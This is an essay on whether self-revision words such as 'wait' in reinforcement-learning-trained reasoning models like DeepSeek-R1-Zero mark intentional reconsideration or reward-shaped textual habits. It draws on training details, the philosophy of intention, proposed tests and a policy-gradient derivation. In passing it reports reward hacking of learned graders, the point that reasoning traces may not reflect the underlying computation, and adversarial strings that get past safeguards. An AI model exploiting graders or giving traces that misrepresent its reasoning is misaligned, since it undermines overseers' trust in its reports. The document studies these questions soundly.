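# Whether self-revision in RL-trained language models reflects intention or reward-shaped habits of text

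## The DeepSeek-R1-Zero report and the dispute it started

Reasoning models are large language models that write out their working before they answer. They often break off partway through a solution, write something like "wait", and recheck an earlier step or try another route. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described a model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, that did this more and more as training went on, although the training rewarded only a correct final answer and a prescribed layout. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) presented the behaviour as a strategy the model had developed on its own. Critics replied that certain strings of text had simply become more probable because the solutions containing them ended in reward. The dispute has since spread to many other models, and it is still about whether the behaviour comes from something like a decision to reconsider or from a habit of writing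 shaped by reward.

A reasoning trace is the text a model writes before its final answer. A revision is any point in the trace where the model re-examines or changes an earlier step or answer, and a revision marker is a word or phrase that usually announces one, such as "wait", "hmm" or "actually". *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), a study of how the R1 models reason, gives "alternatively" as another common marker. Markers and revisions don't always occur together. A model can write "wait" and then continue the same calculation, or fix a sign error without announcing it. Because markers are much easier to count than revisions, much of the evidence in this debate is about markers.

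### From base model to R1-Zero

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token that could come next; a program draws one of them, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Pretraining adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ on an enormous body of text so that the tokens which in fact came next get a higher probability. In symbols, it lowers

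$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t}\log P(x_t \mid x_{<t};\theta),$$

where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $x_{<t}$ is everything before it. This is next-token prediction. Researchers call the resulting model, before any fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, a base model.

Reinforcement learning changes the training objective but not how the model produces text. The model now writes whole attempts at a question, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the tokens of high-scoring attempts more probable and those of low-scoring attempts less so. In this setting the model is called a policy, meaning a rule that gives each possible next token a probability, given the text so far. A "wait" is still one token sampled according to those probabilities. This doesn't settle the dispute, because it would also be true of a model that kept close track of its own errors and wrote "wait"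 only when it found one.

DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, without first fine-tuning it on worked reasoning traces, a procedure known as zero-RL. It used an outcome reward, which depended on the final answer and the format, not on individual steps or on whether a trace contained the word "wait". In mathematics, a rule compared the model's answer with a reference answer and gave 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. DeepSeek excluded proofs because their correctness is hard to check. For programming tasks, test cases checked the answers. A second reward went to attempts that kept their reasoning inside a pair of tags. The prompt asked for reasoning followed by an answer, and DeepSeek deliberately left out any request to reflect or to use a particular strategy. DeepSeek also did not use a second neural network to grade the reasoning, because it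 had found that a policy may learn to exploit such a grader's flaws, which researchers call reward hacking.

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each question, GRPO samples a group of answers, compares each answer's score with the group's average, and makes above-average answers more likely and below-average ones less likely. The adjustment applies to the whole answer, so if a successful trace contains a false start, a "wait", an irrelevant remark and a correct second attempt, GRPO reinforces all of them. An older method, PPO, trains a second network to predict the final reward from a partial answer. One of DeepSeek's reasons for omitting that network was that revision in a long trace may make later text contradict earlier text, which makes the final reward hard to predict partway through.

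### What changed during training

Training greatly improved the model's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students in which every answer is a number. At the start, 15.6% of single attempts were correct. The January preprint reported a final figure of 71.0%. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the peer-reviewed version published in *Nature* that September, reported 77.9%, and 86.7% when the most frequent answer among several attempts was counted. Most of the improvement came on hard problems. On the MATH collection, which sorts its questions into five levels of difficulty, accuracy on the three easiest levels quickly reached 90 to 95% and stayed there, while accuracy on the hardest rose from about 55% to about 90%. Over the same training, the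 traces lengthened from hundreds of tokens to thousands.

To track reflection, DeepSeek asked three experts to suggest words typical of it and merged their lists into one of ten words: "wait", "mistake", "however", "but", "retry", "error", "verify", "wrong", "evaluate" and "check". According to the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1*, the count of these words rose five- to sevenfold over training. "Wait" was nearly absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000.

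Length alone could account for some of the five- to sevenfold rise, which weakens it as evidence. The traces were growing over the same period, DeepSeek's description mentions no correction for length, and "but" and "however" occur in any long piece of argument. The curve for "wait" is harder to explain by length, because the traces grew steadily and the word appeared in bursts. It is good evidence that training changed how often the model wrote "wait", but a word count cannot show whether anything needed reconsidering at the places where the model wrote it.

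### The "aha moment" passage

The best-known exhibit is a single trace from an intermediate version of the model. The question asks for the sum of the real solutions of

$$\sqrt{a-\sqrt{a+x}}=x, \qquad a>1.$$

The model squares both sides, isolates the inner root, squares again and arrives at $x^4-2ax^2-x+(a^2-a)=0$. After an ellipsis, it writes, "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." It then writes that it will re-evaluate step by step, restates the original equation and squares both sides as before. The excerpt breaks off after a proposal to square both sides again.

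The quartic in this often-quoted passage is correct. It factors into $(x^2+x+1-a)(x^2-x-a)$, and the only root that solves the original equation is $(\sqrt{4a-3}-1)/2$. The visible lines before the interruption contain no mistake, and those after it restart the same calculation. There could still have been good reason to stop, because a quartic with a parameter in it looks unpromising, squaring can introduce false solutions, and the omitted text may contain an error that prompted the restart. But the excerpt does not show the model catching an error, and it does not include the final answer. It illustrates what revision looks like on the page but is very weak evidence for what produced the revision.

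The phrase "aha moment" has also changed meaning. In January, DeepSeek used it for a phase of training in which the model learned to spend longer on a problem by reconsidering its first approach, and offered the trace as an illustration. Guo and colleagues instead characterise it by a sudden increase in the use of the word "wait". A writer who now says that a model "had an aha moment" may mean either of these, or only that the model produced a sentence containing those words.

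### Two readings of the same text

DeepSeek's wording in January strongly suggested intention. The report said that reflection and the search for alternatives "arise spontaneously" and that the model "autonomously develops advanced problem-solving strategies", and it attributed the aha moment to the model as well as to the researchers watching it. OpenAI had described its own reasoning model, o1, in similar terms four months earlier. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) says of o1, "It learns to recognize and correct its mistakes", and adds that it learns to try a different approach when the current one fails. OpenAI showed users only a summary of o1's traces, so outsiders could not examine the behaviour behind the claim. DeepSeek released R1-Zero itself, which is probably a large part of why the argument centred on DeepSeek's model.

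DeepSeek made its descriptions less anthropomorphic in response to peer reviewers' comments, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. The *Nature* version drops the sentence about an aha moment "for the model", and its conclusion says only that reflection and self-verification "seemed to emerge organically", but it keeps the phrase "autonomously develops". Other writers mostly used the stronger wording. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey later extended to cover R1, describes a model that "spontaneously learns to pause and re-evaluate its reasoning". *R1-Zero's "Aha Moment" in Visual Reasoning on a 2B Non-SFT Model* (2025), an early attempt to repeat the result with images, includes a table comparing R1 with its imitators, with "yes" and "no" entries in a row labeled "Aha Moment". *Deep Learning for Physicists*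 (2026), an introductory text, repeats DeepSeek's original description almost word for word.

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University who refereed the *Nature* paper, gave the opposing reading, based on how the reward works, in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*. On his account, this kind of training works when the base model already has the right answer among its first fifteen or so guesses, and the training moves that answer to the top. The procedure rewards every token of a trace that ended well, including dead ends and detours, without singling out the parts that helped. Because the text sounds human, readers may be tempted to take it for a record of the model's processing. Kambhampati finds it strange to train on outcomes alone and "delude yourself that it learned something about the process". On this view, "wait" became common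 because it occurred in traces that reached correct answers, so its frequency is not a sign that the model had found a fault.

Kambhampati describes the reward correctly, but his conclusion does not follow from it directly. A reward that ignores the process can still favour one process over another if traces that use it earn the reward more often. His argument does undermine the step from "nobody rewarded revision" to "the model must have chosen it". The claim that nobody taught the model to revise also needs qualifying. DeepSeek acknowledged to the referees that the base model had learned from web pages that include AI-generated text, and *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3-Base writes "wait" before any reinforcement learning. A model could also fall between the two readings if some learned process responds to signs of error without amounting to an intention.

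### Why distilled models are a separate case

R1-Zero has about 670 billion parameters, and few research groups can examine the inner workings of a model that large. Many instead studied the smaller models that DeepSeek released with it. These carry the R1 name, but DeepSeek made them differently, by teaching them to imitate text from the training of R1, the more polished successor to R1-Zero.

When R1 writes that it thinks it has made a mistake, part of the wording comes from an editorial choice by DeepSeek. R1-Zero's traces were hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese, so DeepSeek sampled new traces from it and kept those with correct answers and a readable format. Human annotators rewrote traces in a conversational style, and a language model rewrote more of them following the annotators' example. DeepSeek preferred first-person traces that included reflection and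 verification, and it fine-tuned the base model on thousands of them before starting reinforcement learning again. R1-Zero tends to write "we" or no pronoun at all, while R1 tends to write "I". DeepSeek conceded in the supplement that R1's "vivid reasoning patterns primarily reflect DeepSeek-engineered heuristics", and that they may lead users to trust the model more than they should.

To make its smaller models, DeepSeek sampled traces from a reinforcement-learning stage of R1's training and kept the roughly 600,000 with correct answers. It added about 200,000 examples of other kinds and fine-tuned six existing Qwen and Llama models on the whole set, without reinforcement learning. Models fine-tuned this way, to imitate another reasoning model's traces, are called distilled models. DeepSeek also ran zero-RL on one of the same starting models, which allows a direct comparison between distillation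 and zero-RL.

| Model | Starting model | Imitation of reasoning traces | Reinforcement learning | AIME 2024, single attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | DeepSeek-V3-Base | none | yes, applied directly | 77.9% |
| R1 | DeepSeek-V3-Base | yes, in two stages | yes, in two stages | 79.8% |
| R1-Zero-Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | none | yes, over 10,000 steps | 47.0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | yes | none | 72.6% |

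The two Qwen models began as the same network, and the one trained without reinforcement learning scores about 25 points higher. A distilled model can appear to reason better even if it learned "wait" the way it learned every other word, by predicting it where another model had written it. Its training is still indirectly connected to reward, since DeepSeek discarded the traces that ended in wrong answers, but the trial and error took place in the teacher.

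Guo and colleagues recommended the distilled models for studying the mechanisms behind long reasoning traces, and researchers have used them for this purpose. *Understanding Aha Moments* (2025), for instance, compares "aha" models with "no-aha" models, and all its aha models are distilled ones with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Names can make it easy to miss that a model is distilled. The "DeepSeek-R1-8B" in *Evaluating the effectiveness of open-weight LLMs for multi-domain Bengali text classification* is officially DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model trained to imitate R1.

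Findings about distilled models are only indirect evidence of what reinforcement learning produces. If a distilled model's "wait" serves no function, imitation may have copied the word without whatever process produced it in the teacher. If the word does follow some internal sign of error, that sign may come from Qwen's or Llama's pretraining, or from the imitation. Attributing it to reinforcement learning would require the same measurement on a zero-RL model and its base model.

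## What would make a revision intentional

Whether a model that writes "wait" has decided to reconsider depends partly on what counts as deciding, and philosophers disagree about that even for people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on intention begins with three forms: intention for the future, such as meaning to finish an article by the end of the month; the further intention with which someone acts, as when a writer types to produce an opening sentence; and intentional action itself, such as the typing. A reasoning trace can resemble any of these. The model may write early that it will check its result by substitution, it may redo a line to find a sign error, or the redoing may simply look deliberate. A theory that explains one form well may be little help with another, so it matters which theory a writer has in mind when calling a revision intentional.

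### Acting for a reason

Much of the modern discussion starts from Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957). Anscombe defined intentional actions as those to which "a certain sense of the question 'Why?' is given application", the sense in which a positive answer gives a reason for acting. *Anscombe's Intention*, a University of Notre Dame teaching page on the book, gives an example of a movement that doesn't qualify. Someone who hits another person's arm and says "my hand just flinched" is rejecting the question rather than giving a bad reason, because the movement had a cause but he had no reason for it. O'Brien, in *Actions and questions*, calls the approach strikingly social, since it works from the questions people ask one another.

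The criterion is awkward to apply to a language model, because a model asked why it went back to line three will give a fluent answer whether or not that answer has anything to do with what happened. Anscombe discusses why we take a person to be the sole authority on his own intentions, but nobody has a comparable reason to give a model's answers the same authority. An investigator has to look for the reason, if there is one, in the model's behavior and internal workings.

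Another part of her account transfers more easily, the claim that an action is intentional only under some descriptions. A man may intentionally saw a plank without knowing that it belongs to his neighbour, in which case he does not intentionally saw his neighbour's plank. The descriptions under which an action is intentional can form a chain. Michael Thompson (1998), in the Routledge Encyclopedia's entry *Intention*, discusses Anscombe's best-known case, in which a man moves his arm up and down to pump water, pumps to fill a house's tank, and fills the tank to poison the people inside. If we keep asking him why, his answers come in the reverse of the order in which he would have reasoned from his end to his means.

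The same twenty tokens of a trace can be correctly described as writing "wait", redoing line three, looking for a sign error, lengthening the trace, and raising the chance of reward. One critic holds that the model "only did it for the reward", and another that it was looking for an error. Each may have a true description, because a revision that raises the chance of reward can also be a search for an error. They disagree about which description, if any, gives the model's reason for acting.

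Anscombe also distinguishes expressions of intention from estimates of the future by what would justify them. "I am going to be sick" normally rests on evidence, while "I am going to take a walk" rests, if on anything, on reasons for walking. Thompson explains the related idea of direction of fit with a shopper who carries a list and a detective who follows him, listing whatever he puts in his basket. If list and basket disagree, the shopper corrects the basket, but the detective corrects the list. A model's "let me check this by substitution" could be a forecast of the text to come, like the detective's list, or a standard that the later steps have to meet, like the shopper's, and the wording would be the same.

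### Commitment to a plan

Michael Bratman (1984), in *Two Faces of Intention*, starts from intentions for the future, which he treats as parts of larger plans, and thinks Anscombe was wrong to take intentional action as the basic case. On his view, intentions differ from ordinary desires because they have to be consistent. A person who knows there is no time both to play basketball and to finish a paper today can rationally want to do both, but would be making a mistake to intend both.

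Bratman's *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992) describes what an intention does once formed. His example is his own plan to fly back to San Francisco on Sunday evening. The plan raises the problem of how to get to the airport, which makes new options relevant. Together with his other plans, it also rules some options out. He can't take the afternoon limousine, for example, because he is meeting an old friend then. That leaves a taxi and a bus, and he weighs speed against cost only between those two. When the time comes, the intention normally controls what he does, and until then he is disposed not to reopen the question. Bratman regards this resistance to reconsideration as a defining feature of intention. People have limited time to think, and a plan doesn't save any of that time if they constantly reconsider it.

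By Bratman's standard, the evidence that a revision in a trace is intentional comes from the text before and after the word "wait", rather than from the word itself. If a model drops its plan to solve an equation by squaring, it has reconsidered an intention only if it was committed to squaring, meaning that squaring ruled out other moves and the model kept to it despite small obstacles. Otherwise it has only changed the topic. Likewise, it has adopted a new intention only if the new method constrains what it does next. A trace that tries five methods and drops each after two lines contains a lot of revision but is rather poor evidence of intention.

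His account also complicates a simple opposition between habit and intention, because people seldom deliberate about whether to reconsider. Suppose Bratman has chosen the theatre over a piano concert and finds at the door that the tickets cost more than he expected. He will probably either go in or think again, without first asking whether thinking again is worthwhile. His background habits of noticing problems settle which he does. Other things equal, good habits lead people to reconsider a plan only when doing so would change it and the gain would justify the extra thought. A habitual "wait" could therefore come between two genuine intentions. Bratman's standard for good habits is harder to apply to a model like R1-Zero. Its reward depended on the answer and the format, so spending a few hundred extra tokens on rechecking did not directly reduce it.

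An intentional revision also doesn't require a prior intention to revise. In *Two Faces of Intention*, Bratman imagines playing two video games at once, one with each hand, and trying to hit a target in each. He knows the games are linked so that he cannot hit both targets. But each target is hard to hit and there is a reward for hitting either, so it makes sense to try for both. If he hits target 1 through skill, he hits it intentionally. Yet he can't have intended to hit it, because by symmetry he would also have intended to hit target 2, and he would then hold two intentions that he knew he could not both carry out. Bratman concludes that doing something intentionally requires intending something, but not necessarily that very thing. By the same reasoning, a model would not need a plan to go back at line seven for its revision to be intentional, and a goal of solving the problem might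 be enough.

### Attribution earned by prediction

Bratman describes a particular state of mind, while Daniel Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, asks how well a certain way of predicting behaviour works. To take the intentional stance towards something is to treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want given its purpose, and predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. Dennett uses "intentional" in its older philosophical sense, which applies to beliefs and desires because they are about something, so his account covers far more than intentions. He claims that anything whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and extensively really does have beliefs.

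Dennett contrasts the intentional stance with two other ways of predicting what a thing will do. Someone taking the physical stance uses the laws of physics and the thing's material constitution. Someone taking the design stance assumes that the thing will do what it is designed to do. Almost anyone can predict this way when an alarm clock will ring, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. Dennett answers the objection that the intentional stance works on everything by requiring that it yield predictions we didn't already have. The lectern in his lecture room fails this test. It stays exactly where it is, as it would if it believed itself to be at the centre of the civilised world and wanted to remain there, but we could already predict that it would stay. Anyone is free to take the stance, but Dennett insists that whether it succeeds is an objective fact.

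For revision, the rival to an intentional explanation would be a design-level rule, for instance that the model writes "wait" after most intermediate results, at about the same rate whatever the result. Someone taking the intentional stance would predict that the model goes back when a result conflicts with the question, leaves sound lines alone and stops once the conflict is gone. If that prediction is no more accurate than the simple rule, describing what the model was trying to do adds as little as it does for the lectern. If it is much more accurate, Dennett would say that we are justified in attributing an intention to the model.

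A system that passes Dennett's test for belief may qualify only in a modest sense. Dennett is willing, half in jest, to credit a thermostat with a handful of beliefs, but he says they are barely about heat, because the same device attached to other equipment could regulate the water in a tank. If the thermostat could also recognize shivering people, knew some geography and had to buy its own fuel, it would be harder to find another role that it fit. A mechanism that detects errors could sit quite low on this scale and still pass Dennett's test, without the commitment that Bratman has in mind.

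### A causal definition on one small example

In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) try to define "acting for a reason" precisely enough to test on a machine. Their definition concerns the intention with which an agent acts. Suppose Alice waters her plants and they grow. She intended the growth, on this definition, if some other action would have been just as good for her had the plants been guaranteed to grow under that action too. For example, she would not water them if they were certain to grow anyway.

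The formal condition compares the policy $\pi$ that the agent follows with an alternative $\hat{\pi}$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum U\Big]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{\hat{\pi}}\Big[\sum U_{Y_{\pi|W}}\Big].$$

The left side is the total value the agent expects from what it does. The right side is the value it would expect from the alternative if a set of outcomes $Y$ still happened, in a set of circumstances $W$, as they would have under $\pi$. For illustration, suppose Alice values growth at 10 and the effort of watering at $-1$, and nothing grows without water. Watering gives her $10-1=9$, and not watering gives 0. If the growth were guaranteed, not watering would give 10. The inequality $9\le 10$ holds, so she intended the growth. Watering also wets the path. If only the wet path were guaranteed, not watering would still give 0. Since $9\le 0$ is false, the wet path was a side effect.

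The inequality would also hold if both growth and a wet path were guaranteed, so the definition adds that $Y$ and $W$ must contain nothing superfluous. Guaranteeing growth is enough on its own, so the wet path is excluded. The same requirement excludes irrelevant circumstances. In a week when rain would have made the plants grow anyway, Alice does not intentionally cause the growth, because her watering made no difference to it.

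Applying this condition requires knowing what the agent values and what it believes about causes, which nobody can observe directly in a language model. Ward and colleagues therefore add a behavioural version, which fixes the outcome from outside and checks whether the agent changes what it does. For a revision, one could correct the faulty line before the model reaches the point where it would have gone back. If the model now carries on, correcting that line was plausibly its reason for going back. If it still writes "wait" and goes back, correcting the line was not a sufficient reason on its own, though it could have been one of several.

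This is the most usable of the definitions, but it has two weaknesses when applied to traces. First, as Ward and colleagues acknowledge, it is very permissive. Almost any system that adapts to changed circumstances can count as having intentions, including a thermostat that turns off the heating when someone warms the room by other means. Second, the behavioural and subjective definitions may not coincide for language models. Ward and colleagues prove that they do coincide when the system acts optimally under every intervention and changes its policy only for a strict gain, but they say it is unclear how far language models meet such conditions.

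The other weakness is that an intervention made in words may change more than the outcome. In their example, GPT-4 translates French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refuses when the user adds "I already know how to make C-4". A naive application of the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended the user to learn how to make explosives. Perhaps it had not identified what the instructions were for until the added sentence named the explosive, or perhaps the sentence changed the balance between being helpful and being harmless. Inserting a line into a trace to say that step three is correct has the same problem. The model can still doubt step three, and the line adds new words to the text that determines the next token.

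Ward and colleagues also say that their definition captures commitment, because an agent that chooses a whole policy settles its future decisions in advance. But a trained language model's policy is fixed before a trace begins, so every trace is committed in that sense, even an aimless one. The definition therefore leaves open Bratman's question of whether a plan adopted partway through a trace constrains the rest of it.

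### The case against such language, and a reply

Subbarao Kambhampati expands on his objection to DeepSeek's claims in a position paper written with his research group, *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2025). They argue that calling intermediate tokens "thinking" leads users to trust wrong answers and researchers to ask the wrong questions. Models learn from human writing, so they would produce "hmm" and "aha!" where people would, whether or not the words served the same purposes as they do for people. Any match between a trace's meaning and the computation behind it may be a coincidence inherited from the training data.

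Their alternative is to think of a trace as an addition to the prompt. For a task $T$ there may be some extra text $PA$ that makes a correct solution more likely,

$$P\big(\text{solved}\mid T+PA\big) > P\big(\text{solved}\mid T\big),$$

and a reasoning model has learned to supply such text for itself. Nothing in the inequality requires $PA$ to make sense to a reader. "Wait" might help in the way that a well-chosen but meaningless string sometimes helps an attacker get past a model's safeguards. Kambhampati and colleagues offer this as speculation worth investigating.

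One of their arguments concerns the "aha moment". A person's "aha" can mark a sudden change of internal state, but they write that this reading is unwarranted for models which "do not have any such internal state", because the network's next run differs from the one before the "aha" only by that one extra token in its input.

The remark about the extra token is true, but it proves less than they want. Write $h_t=f_\theta(x_1,\dots,x_t)$ for everything the network computes at position $t$ from the text so far. With the parameters fixed, $h_t$ depends only on that text, so the model has no private thoughts that could vary while the text stayed the same. But $h_t$ may still differ greatly between a trace whose third line contains a mistake and one whose third line is sound, and a monitoring process would need such a difference. The change might also come before the "aha", and comparing the runs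 on either side of that token would then miss it. Whether a model has internal states that track its errors is an empirical question that this argument can't settle.

The main position of Kambhampati and colleagues doesn't depend on the argument. They object to treating traces as explanations for readers. They explicitly exempt research into how the tokens help the model, and they accept that tokens can have interpretable meaning but deny that they must. They also note that people's after-the-fact explanations may reveal little about the processing behind them. A person can have motives and still describe them poorly, so an unreliable trace does not by itself show that there was no reason for the revision.

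This leaves room for a limited use of intentional language. Ward and colleagues answer the worry about anthropomorphism by tying "intends" to an intervention that could show the word doesn't apply, and Dennett would drop the word wherever it didn't improve prediction. On those terms, "the model went back to fix the sign" is a hypothesis about what would happen under other conditions. But I think the critics are right that we can't infer an intention from the text alone, because both sides expect a model trained on human writing to produce first-person sentences about having spotted a mistake.

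The position paper uses the word "commitment" for tool calls, in which a model sends an instruction to an outside program and may be unable to undo its effect in the world. Bratman uses the word for the way a plan constrains other plans. His plan for Sunday does this before he has bought a ticket, and a model's plan to check a result by substitution could constrain its later steps without any effect outside the trace.

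### Why a history of reward doesn't settle the matter

A revision can be both shaped by reward and meant by the model, though much of the argument about R1-Zero treats these as competing explanations. Reward explains how the network came to have its parameters, while intention concerns what in the finished network produces this revision now. Two pupils whose teacher marks only their final answers might both, over a year, take to writing "check" beside their working. The same marking scheme shaped both habits, but only one pupil is checking, by rereading the line and changing it if it is wrong. The other writes the word and moves on, having picked up the habit because the marks happened to be good on a number of days when they did so.

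Ward and colleagues discuss a machine version from the video game CoinRun, in which agents earn reward for reaching a coin. An agent trained with the coin always at the far right of the level learned to run there, and it ignored coins that researchers later put elsewhere. An agent trained with coins in many places learned to go for the coin. By the behavioural definition, the second agent intended to get the coin, while getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for the first agent's behaviour. Both agents learned their behaviour because coins brought reward, so the researchers had to move the coin to tell them apart.

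So pointing to the reward does not show that revision is unintentional, but training history is still evidence. If writing "wait" at random would have earned as much reward as a real check, outcome reward gave the check no advantage, and there is more reason to suspect a habit. How reward reinforces the tokens of a trace therefore affects how plausible intention and habit each are before anyone examines the finished model.

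### Whether a full mechanism would leave intention anything to do

Intention might still help explain a revision even if researchers could trace every step by which a network's activations lead to a high probability for "wait". Their explanation would consist of numbers and matrix multiplications, with no mention of goals.

The same reasoning would imply that humans have no intentions once neuroscience was complete, which is a reason to doubt it. It also conflicts with at least one standard theory of intention. Ferrero's *Intention* summarises the philosopher Donald Davidson's early view that to act intentionally is to be caused to act by a suitably related pair of mental states, an attitude in favour of some end and a belief about how to bring it about. If that is right, an action is intentional because of how it is caused, and a mechanistic account of "wait", even a complete one, could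 show either that something in the network plays those two roles or that nothing does.

Dennett replies by imagining Martians so good at physics that they can predict every human movement from the particles alone. When a stockbroker orders 500 shares of General Motors, they can predict the exact motion of his fingers on the telephone. But indefinitely many other finger movements, or a different voice saying different words, would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market. If the Martians failed to see this, they would miss a real pattern despite their perfect predictions.

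This reply applies to traces only if different wordings lead to the same correction. If a model returns to a faulty line and corrects it in the same way whether it first writes "wait", "hmm, that looks off" or no announcement at all, then a token-by-token account would miss what those cases share. If only the token "wait" triggers the rewriting, whatever the line before it contains, then there was no such pattern. A critic could also object that a useful pattern needn't be a cause. The interventions of Ward and colleagues address this objection better than Dennett's story does, because they test whether the behaviour would change if the supposed goal were already secure.

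Sampling also adds luck, since a "wait" with a probability of one in ten might easily not have appeared. Bratman allows that people occasionally settle on one of several equally attractive options, and a traveller who tosses a coin to choose between two hotels still intends to stay at the one chosen. On that view, the luck that seems to count against intention matters less than whether the later steps follow the new course.

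### Three accounts and six tests

The choice between intention and habit leaves out a middle case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on action distinguishes several levels, including involuntary behaviour, goal-directed activity (its example is a spider) and intentional action. Revision needs a similar division. On the habit account, revision is a learned pattern of text that appears largely regardless of whether anything is wrong. On the monitoring account, a learned internal process responds to signs of error or doubt and produces the revision, but this alone doesn't make the revision intentional. On the intention account, a represented goal and a commitment govern the revision and the steps after it. These labels are this report's own, and the people in the dispute don't generally use them.

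The intention account is deliberately demanding and draws mostly on Bratman. Under Dennett's criterion, or the behavioural one from Ward and colleagues, an error detector would count as having intentions, and the second and third accounts would merge. Someone who prefers these weaker definitions can reasonably call a well-functioning monitor intentional, and would disagree with this report only about terminology. Different accounts may also be true of different revisions in the same model, or in the same trace.

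| Test | Habit | Monitoring | Intention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does revision follow errors more than correct steps? | Little difference between lines that look alike | Yes, or at least it follows internal signs of doubt | Yes, and it also follows correct steps on a route unlikely to reach the goal |
| Does it improve the answer? | No more than extra text or a fresh attempt would | Often, if the model can repair what it detects | Often, through changes aimed at the goal |
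| Does it follow an internal change of belief about the answer? | Not consistently | Yes, a change or a rise in doubt comes first | Yes, and later steps act on the new belief |
| Does it survive removal of the marker? | No, if the marker word sets off the routine | Yes | Yes, in other words or with no announcement |
| Does it change when the goal or the cost of error changes? | Only if the new wording happens to trigger it | Possibly, but the account doesn't require it | Yes, in the direction that serves the goal |
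| Does an announced plan bind later steps? | Only as far as such phrases usually precede such steps | No prediction | Yes, until there is good reason to drop it |

In the third test, "belief" means only the answer that the model's internal state currently favours, and how strongly. Researchers can estimate both with a probe, a small classifier that reads them from the network's activations.

The first four tests mainly separate habit from monitoring and intention, so passing all four would support monitoring and intention equally. Each test can also mislead. Errors tend to produce ugly expressions and long detours, so a habit of revising after ugly expressions will follow errors without detecting them. A habit can also improve answers by giving the model a second try. And a model that monitors its work may detect an error it can't fix, so a revision that leaves the answer wrong doesn't rule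 out error detection.

The fifth test bears more directly on intention, but changing the instructions can produce a misleading result. A prompt saying that mistakes would have serious consequences contains words that often precede careful-sounding prose, so a model could respond to those words out of habit. Extra checking would be stronger evidence of intention if it were concentrated on the steps where a mistake would do the most damage.

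The plan test is the closest to Bratman's idea and probably the hardest to run well. After "I'll verify this by substitution", a substitution is the most likely continuation in ordinary mathematical writing, so a model can do what it announced without being committed to it. Deleting the announcement doesn't help much, because the text may be the only place a language model can keep a plan. Keeping a plan there doesn't by itself count against the model, since Thompson's shopper also keeps his plan on paper. A better test would disrupt the steps after the announcement, for example by inserting a tempting shortcut, and check whether the model returns to the substitution, as the shopper would correct his basket, or carries on with whatever continuation is now most likely.

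## How reward for correct answers alone can produce revision

An outcome reward can change how often a model writes "wait", and in which places, through the policy gradient, the direction in which training has to move the model's parameters to raise its average reward. For a question $q$, write $o=(o_1,\dots,o_T)$ for a complete attempt of $T$ tokens and $R(o)$ for its reward, 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The average reward of a policy $\pi_\theta$ is

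$$J(\theta)=\sum_{o}\pi_\theta(o\mid q)\,R(o).$$

Only the probabilities depend on $\theta$. Since $\nabla\pi=\pi\,\nabla\log\pi$, and since the log-probability of an attempt is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, the gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}_{o\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[R(o)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(o_t\mid q,o_{<t})\Big].$$

Each term in the inner sum is the change in parameters that would make one token more probable where it occurred. The same $R(o)$ multiplies every term, so a "wait" gets as much credit as the line that solved the problem.

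Training usually subtracts a baseline from the reward, so that an attempt counts for something only if it did better or worse than expected. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* goes through the standard proof that this leaves the average gradient unchanged: the probabilities at any place sum to one, so a constant push on every possible token cancels out. GRPO's baseline is the group's average. With $G$ attempts and rewards $R_1,\dots,R_G$, every token of attempt $i$ gets the advantage

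$$\hat{A}_i=\frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}.$$

Take a group of four in which only the first attempt is right, so that the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25\times0.75}\approx0.433$. The right attempt gets $0.75/0.433\approx1.73$ and each wrong one gets $-0.25/0.433\approx-0.58$. Now suppose that "wait" occurs once in the right attempt and once in one of the wrong ones, and made no difference in either. Leaving aside a further division by length, its two weights add up to about 1.15, and this update makes the word more common. (If all four attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.)

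### What happens over many attempts

Kambhampati's complaint that this procedure rewards dead ends and detours is correct for any one trace. Over many traces the picture changes, because a useless word turns up in failures as well as successes. Suppose that at some place in a trace the model writes "wait" with probability $p$. Let $Q_w$ be its chance of ending with the right answer if it does, and $Q_o$ its chance if it writes something else. Before GRPO's scaling, the average push on the raw score that the network gives "wait" at that place is

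$$p(1-p)\,(Q_w-Q_o).$$

Random sampling works like a small randomised trial. From the same text, some attempts continue with "wait" and others don't, and training compares the rewards they receive. If the word makes no difference to the expected reward, then $Q_w=Q_o$ and the average update to its probability is zero. Outcome reward therefore carries some information, though very noisy, about which parts of a trace helped.

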